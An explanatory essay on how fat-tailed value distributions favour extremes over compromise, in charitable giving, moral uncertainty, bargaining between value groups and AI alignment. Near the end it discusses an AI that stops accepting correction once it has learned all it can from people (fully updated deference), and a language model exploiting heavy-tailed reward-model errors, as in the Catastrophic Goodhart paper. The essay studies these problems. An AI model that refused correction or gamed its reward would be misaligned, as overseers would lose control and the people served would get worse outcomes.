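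Caviola and Greene (2023), in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, tested whether people want to divide their donations in this way. In their first experiment, 895 Americans decided how much of $100 to donate and how much to keep, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision. When participants had to choose between their favourite charity and a highly effective one, 18 per cent chose the effective one. When they could also split the donation equally, 52 per cent did so. The average donation to the effective charity rose 76 per cent, from $8.23 to $14.51, and total giving didn't change significantly.

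A later experiment with 242 people helps explain why. Each participant chose several times between giving everything to the favourite and splitting the donation in a fixed proportion. Raising the favourite's share from 10 to 40 per cent increased the proportion of participants who accepted the split from 31 to 46 per cent. Raising it from 60 to 90 per cent increased acceptance only from 59 to 64 per cent. Donors seem to get most of the satisfaction of supporting a favourite from the first part of the donation. The earlier calculations assumed that half the money gets half the result, so they understate the appeal of splitting for donors like these.

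Diminishing returns therefore favour a compromise when a very high score is worth little more than a fairly high one. But when the first dollars given to a project do the most good, or bring the donor the most satisfaction, diminishing returns favour spreading money across several projects.

The authors then built Giving Multiplier, a donation website that also adds matching funds for donors who give more to the effective charity. By the end of 2021 it had raised more than $1.5 million, over $1 million of it for effective charities. This shows the idea can work outside an experiment, although there was no control group and the matching funds may account for some of the success. The result may not hold everywhere. In an exploratory study with Indian participants, 42 per cent chose the effective charity even without the option to split, and adding that option didn't increase donations to that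 charity.

These experiments compared the barbell with its two ends. Participants could not choose a single charity that was both fairly important to them personally and fairly effective, so the experiments don't show whether donors would prefer the barbell to a compromise.

### More than two values

In reply to Schubert, niplav says that a barbell works best when there are only a few values that one doesn't want to compare. The scores alone don't support this, because the barbell's proportional lead is about the same with ten axes as with two. With ten independent lognormal axes, a donor who divides the money equally among ten extremes gets about 5.6 on each axis, while an even compromise on the smooth frontier gets about 3.4.

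Compromise looks worse with a real list of values. Hardly any option does well on ten unrelated values at once, and the best-balanced option among 10,000 would typically score only about 1.3 on the value where it does worst.

niplav's remark makes more sense as a point about practical costs. Ten axes mean ten searches for an outstanding project, and several candidates to examine in each search if the donor wants protection from the winner's curse. Projects also have overheads. Suppose each one uses up 5 per cent of the donor's total budget before it achieves anything. With two axes the barbell still wins easily, by about 22 to 14 on each. With ten, every project gets a tenth of the money and loses half of that to overheads, so the barbell's score falls to 2.8, while a compromise on the smooth frontier pays the overhead once and scores 3.2.

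## Applying the argument to moral uncertainty and to values for AI

The calculations so far apply whatever the two axes measure, so each axis could be the worth of an option according to one moral theory. The question would then be whether someone unsure between two theories should choose an option that both rate fairly highly. This application goes beyond the post. In notes on ethics, niplav (2021) reports "high moral uncertainty" and names consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, as a favourite theory, but doesn't connect this with fat tails or compromise.

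### Weighing two moral theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given moral theory. To apply the rule, you multiply the choiceworthiness each theory assigns to an option by your credence in that theory, which is the probability you give to its being correct. You then add up the results for each option and choose the one with the highest total. They argue that this is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and that treating moral uncertainty differently would be arbitrary.

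The rule can favour a compromise that is wrong according to every theory. In one of the book's examples, Susan must decide how to use a medicine and thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. One option is permissible on the first view and extremely wrong on the second, another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong on both. MacAskill and colleagues think she should choose the third, which has the highest expected choiceworthiness if "slightly wrong" is less than half as bad as "extremely wrong". Her frontier curves outward under the same condition.

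Susan is lucky to have such an option. The table below gives the expected choiceworthiness of the two extremes and the even compromise from the earlier list of 10,000 options, with the scores now coming from two moral theories. It shows how the distribution of scores matters.

| Option | 20% credence in first theory | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: (3.85, 0) | 0.77 | 1.93 | 3.08 |
| Normal: (0, 3.85) | 3.08 | 1.93 | 0.77 |
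| Normal: (2.72, 2.72) | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Lognormal: (47, 1) | 10.2 | 24 | 37.8 |
| Lognormal: (1, 47) | 37.8 | 24 | 10.2 |
| Lognormal: (15, 15) | 15 | 15 | 15 |

With normal scores, the compromise is the best choice whenever the credence in the first theory is between about 29 and 71 per cent, so only someone fairly confident in one theory should choose an extreme. With lognormal scores, the compromise isn't the best choice at any credence, so even someone with no idea which theory is right should choose the option that one of the theories ranks highest.

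### When the theories have no common scale

These sums assume that a point on one theory's scale is worth the same as a point on the other's, and there may be no fact about whether it is. If a theory ranks every option and gamble consistently, numbers can represent its ranking, but multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, gives numbers that represent it equally well.

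MacAskill and colleagues show how hard it is to find a common unit even for two similar theories. Utilitarianism counts everyone's wellbeing equally, while prioritarianism gives more weight to the worse off. Both hold that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but this agreement doesn't fix an exchange rate between their units. Suppose a drug gives each person nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Saving a 16-year-old is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian. Saving a 64-year-old is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian, so the exchange rate depends on the age of the person saved.

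In the normal case, if we multiply the second theory's scores by 10, the compromise wins only when credence in the first theory is between 81 and 96 per cent. In the lognormal case, the same change raises the credence in the first theory at which one extreme overtakes the other from 50 to 91 per cent. The compromise still never wins, and no other multiplier would change that, just as no exchange rate did for the campaigner.

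Taking logarithms of the scores would favor the compromise, as it did for the campaigner, but it isn't a permissible change of units here because the scores have to represent how the theory ranks gambles. If a theory gives three options scores of 47, 15 and 1, it implies that a coin flip between the first and last is better than getting the middle one for certain. If the theory's supporters would reject that gamble, the scores are wrong, and the correct ones have a thinner tail. A theory that ranks options but not gambles has no tail to measure.

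For theories without a common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting, which rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance (a measure of spread around the average) to give equally credible theories an equal say. But suppose one theory's scores are normal and the other's are lognormal with a sigma of 1. After rescaling, the highest score among 10,000 options is under 4 standard deviations above average on the first theory and about 21 on the second, so if the theories are equally credible, the second theory's favourite wins easily. MacAskill and colleagues would probably accept this, since they want a theory with a few outlying scores to keep a wider range than one that sorts nearly everything into two groups.

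A theory with huge scores can also dominate a decision when the decision-maker gives it little credence, a problem known as fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. Utilitarianism gives the left room −1 and the right room −2, while a rule-based theory gives them −10,000 and −1,000. With 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, the expected scores are about −101 and −12, so the robot goes right, even though utilitarianism scores the left room higher. This happens because the theories' scores differ so much in scale, and it can happen without a fat tail in either theory.

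Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with a trimmed average or a median, weighted by credence. The median prevents fanaticism, but it can also favour an extreme over a good compromise. With only two theories, the weighted median is the score from whichever theory has more than half the credence. Someone with 60 per cent credence in the first theory would choose (3.85, 0) over (2.72, 2.72), although the second option is the better hedge.

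### Multiplying the scores

A bargaining rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash gives a different answer. Under this rule, two bargainers should choose the outcome with the highest product of their gains, each measured from what that bargainer would get without an agreement. If we treat the two theories as bargainers who would each get zero without an agreement, each lognormal extreme has a product of 47 (47 × 1) and the compromise has a product of 225 (15 × 15). Nash's rule therefore picks the compromise if the chooser must take one option whole. If the chooser can divide a budget or hold a lottery, an even split between the extremes gives each theory 24, for a product of 576, so the rule picks the split.

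The rule needs no exchange rate, since doubling one theory's scores doubles every product and leaves their ranking unchanged. It favours compromise because maximising the product also maximises the sum of logarithms, and taking logarithms removes the fat tail. Someone who accepts the original scores at face value has no reason to use logarithms.

The answer also depends on the scores assigned to having no agreement. If those scores were 100 points lower for both theories, the products would be about 14,800 for each extreme and 13,200 for the compromise, so the rule would pick an extreme. Real bargainers would face some outcome without a deal, but it is much less clear what the equivalent is for one person weighing two theories.

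### Two parties instead of two theories

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considers groups with different values competing for control of the future. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of building the first human-level AI and imposing its values. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the contest has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists may care most about species diversity and large animals, and the welfarists could concentrate on removing insects. A deal along these lines might be worth 60 to each.

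Tomasik expects an outward-curving frontier like this one whenever two sets of values aren't complete opposites, but fat tails are a reason to doubt that. If the available futures scored (47, 1), (1, 47) and (15, 15), evenly matched sides would each expect 24 from the contest and should refuse the compromise, which would give them only 15 each.

If they can divide the resources instead of fighting, though, and each use half in its own way, they get 24 each without the risk of a fight or the resources it would use up. An inward-curving frontier counts against a single blended future, but not against an agreement to share. Tomasik adds that even parties who don't mind risk can gain by trading. If one side needs planets for their metals and the other needs stars for their energy, both can do better than with equal shares of everything.

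Sharing fails when returns increase with scale. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. As in the earlier example where the benefit was the square of the effort, this agent would rather gamble than take half, though the two sides could still agree to a lottery instead of a war. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also argues that trade could bring large gains. People with ordinary values might take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. The essay also describes "hybrid goods", which score well on two views at once. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they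 could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

A hybrid good is a compromise option, so whether one exists depends on how value is distributed. Forethought doubts that hybrids will much help people who value every extra unit of resources equally and have very particular ideas about how best to use them. Two such groups may do no better by compromising than by each keeping its own share. They may even gain less from trade when their views seem similar. For example, people who worship different gods compete over the same thing, while either group could strike a good bargain with an environmentalist.

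### How unequal the best futures might be

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay, argues that the best uses of resources probably produce far more value per unit of resources than almost any others. One reason it gives is that value may be a product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a serious failure in one removes most of the value. In its toy model, the value of a future is the product of five independent numbers between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48.

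This model has no fat tail in the strict sense, because no future can score above 1, but it still favours extremes. If two groups rated 1,000 futures independently in this way, only about one future would score above 0.18 for both, whereas an even split between their favourites would give each group about 0.25.

The direct evidence for fat tails is weaker here than it was for charities. Forethought cites fat tails in wealth, city sizes and scientific citations, and a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. This evidence makes a fat tail plausible but doesn't show how fat it is, and the survey measured intensity, which isn't the same as value. Forethought adds that anyone unsure whether the tail is fat should expect a fat-tailed distribution. This holds for sufficiently extreme scores, but a small chance of a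 fat tail may make little difference when there are only a few options.

On some less demanding moral views, modest resources are enough to achieve most of the possible value. *Convergence and Compromise* recommends giving those views a small share of resources, because doing so takes little away from the other views.

### Threats and other obstacles to a deal

All these agreements work only if the parties keep them. Tomasik warns that enforcement would be much harder in an unregulated race to build AI than in a society with courts and contracts. Forethought is more hopeful, because superintelligent AI might make contracts unbreakable and negotiation very easy. But it also thinks bargaining could end badly if a few people hold all the power, or if a majority bans things that only a minority values.

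Threats are a more serious danger. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat them unless Bob hands over resources. Nash's rule doesn't protect Bob, because a credible threat changes what he would get without a deal. Suppose they can divide resources to reach any point between (47, 1) and (1, 47), with Alice's score first. If both would get 0 without a deal, they settle on 24 each. If Alice's threat lowers Bob's score without a deal to −20, she gets 34 and he gets 14. If Bob refuses and she carries out the threat, the loss could be far greater, especially on views where suffering counts for more than happiness.

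The timing of a bargain also matters, because people who get diminishing returns from resources now may not later. Forethought notes that many people's strongest wants take few resources to satisfy, so they might agree now to leave most of the cosmos to others. Once they are very rich, those wants will already be met, and they may value each further galaxy as much as the last.

### Goodhart's law

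A LessWrong commenter on *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* connects the post to two problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, as when a school teaches only to the test. The commenter suggests that a proxy for what we value often has several parts, and that a powerful optimiser may raise the total most by maximising a few parts and neglecting the rest. The post's argument for choosing an extreme applies here too, but the neglected parts may be things people care about.

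The commenter also suggests that diminishing returns can prevent this. Human senses respond less and less to each increase in a stimulus, which may stop people from pursuing one kind of reward at the expense of everything else.

The other problem is fully updated deference. One proposal for keeping an AI under control is to make it uncertain about its goals, so that it lets people correct it in order to learn what they want. But the AI may eventually learn everything it can from them. It would then have no reason to accept correction, even if it were still unsure between several goals.

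The AI's reason to defer disappears whatever the frontier's shape, so the commenter's claim that this problem assumes an inward-curving frontier seems too strong. The shape does affect how much people could lose. Suppose the AI is evenly split between two goals, only one of which is right. With the normal scores, it chooses the compromise and achieves 71 per cent of what was possible on the right goal, but with the lognormal scores it chooses an extreme and achieves only about 2 per cent if it picks the wrong one.

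*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a mathematical account of a related failure in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a reward model to predict what people will approve of, then train a language model to score highly on it. The reward is the true value of an answer plus an error. To limit the damage from errors, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

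Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the error has a heavy tail. Some of the model's possible answers will then get rewards far above their true value. Producing these answers slightly more often raises the average reward a lot but barely changes the model's overall behaviour, so the penalty stays small. The average reward can then rise without limit while the true value does not improve. But if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

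The earlier lists of options show why. If one axis is an answer's true quality and the other is its error, and both are normally distributed, the answer with the highest total scores 2.72 on each, so its quality is still good. If quality is normal but error is lognormal, the answer with the highest total is at (0, 47), so its quality is average and its score comes from the error. The commenter had set aside errors of this kind as a separate matter from neglecting parts of what we value, so the theorem supports a related claim rather than the commenter's own.

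Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models that were small even by 2024 standards. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and searched for texts with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked light-tailed overall, although one test was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. But Kwa and colleagues warn that later reward models may differ, and that error and true value are probably not independent in practice.

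### Programs that combine moral theories

A few researchers have designed AI systems to act on several moral theories at once. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes software agents trained on simple grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent intervenes. In one version, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Under utilitarianism, these options score −1, −2 and minus the number of people in the group. Under a rule-based theory, they score −4, −1 and 0.

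Diverting the trolley is the compromise. Under a method called Nash voting, theories compete by spending limited budgets of votes to get the results they prefer. The method does not involve maximising a product. The agents almost never chose the compromise, because each theory did best by spending all its votes on its favourite option, and the theory with more credence won. Variance voting chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close.

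The scores made that compromise a good one. Whenever the group has at least three people, the scores for diverting the trolley lie beyond the straight line between those of the other two options. With a group of ten, if the scores are comparable, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would mean diverting the trolley at any credence in utilitarianism between 11 and 75 per cent. The experiment shows that a voting method can miss a good compromise, but it doesn't test what happens when the middle option is poor.

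Another version, which comes a little closer to fat tails, shows that one extreme score can change the choice between two ordinary options. It adds a "doomsday" option that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the rule-based theory, and is never the best option under either theory. But it greatly increases the variance of the utilitarian scores, so variance voting shrinks all of them and the agent more often does nothing.

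Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, let credence in a moral theory vary by action. In one example, a firefighting robot must choose between saving scarce insulin in one room and an unconscious patient in another. It can't reliably predict the insulin's long-term benefits, so it gives utilitarianism less weight when judging the option of saving the insulin. The paper offers proofs and worked examples, with scores from 0 to 4. Neither the paper nor Ecoffet and Lehman's main experiments test fat-tailed values.

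The method can even choose an option that every theory ranks lower. In one example, two theories score the left room 1 and 4 and the right room 0 and 3, so both rank the left room higher. After the robot adjusts its credences separately for each room, the left room gets 2.2 and the right gets 2.61. Szabo and Modgil defend this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. But the result depends on where each theory's scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores doesn't change its ranking, but the left room then gets 1 and the right gets 0.

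Varying credences could also make the compromise the best choice in the lognormal example. Suppose someone has equal credence in both theories but doubts the enormous score each gives its top option, and so lowers the credence behind that score to 20 per cent. Each extreme is then worth 10.2, and the compromise is still worth 15. The earlier result, that the compromise never wins, holds only if we give a theory's highest score as much credence as its ordinary ones.
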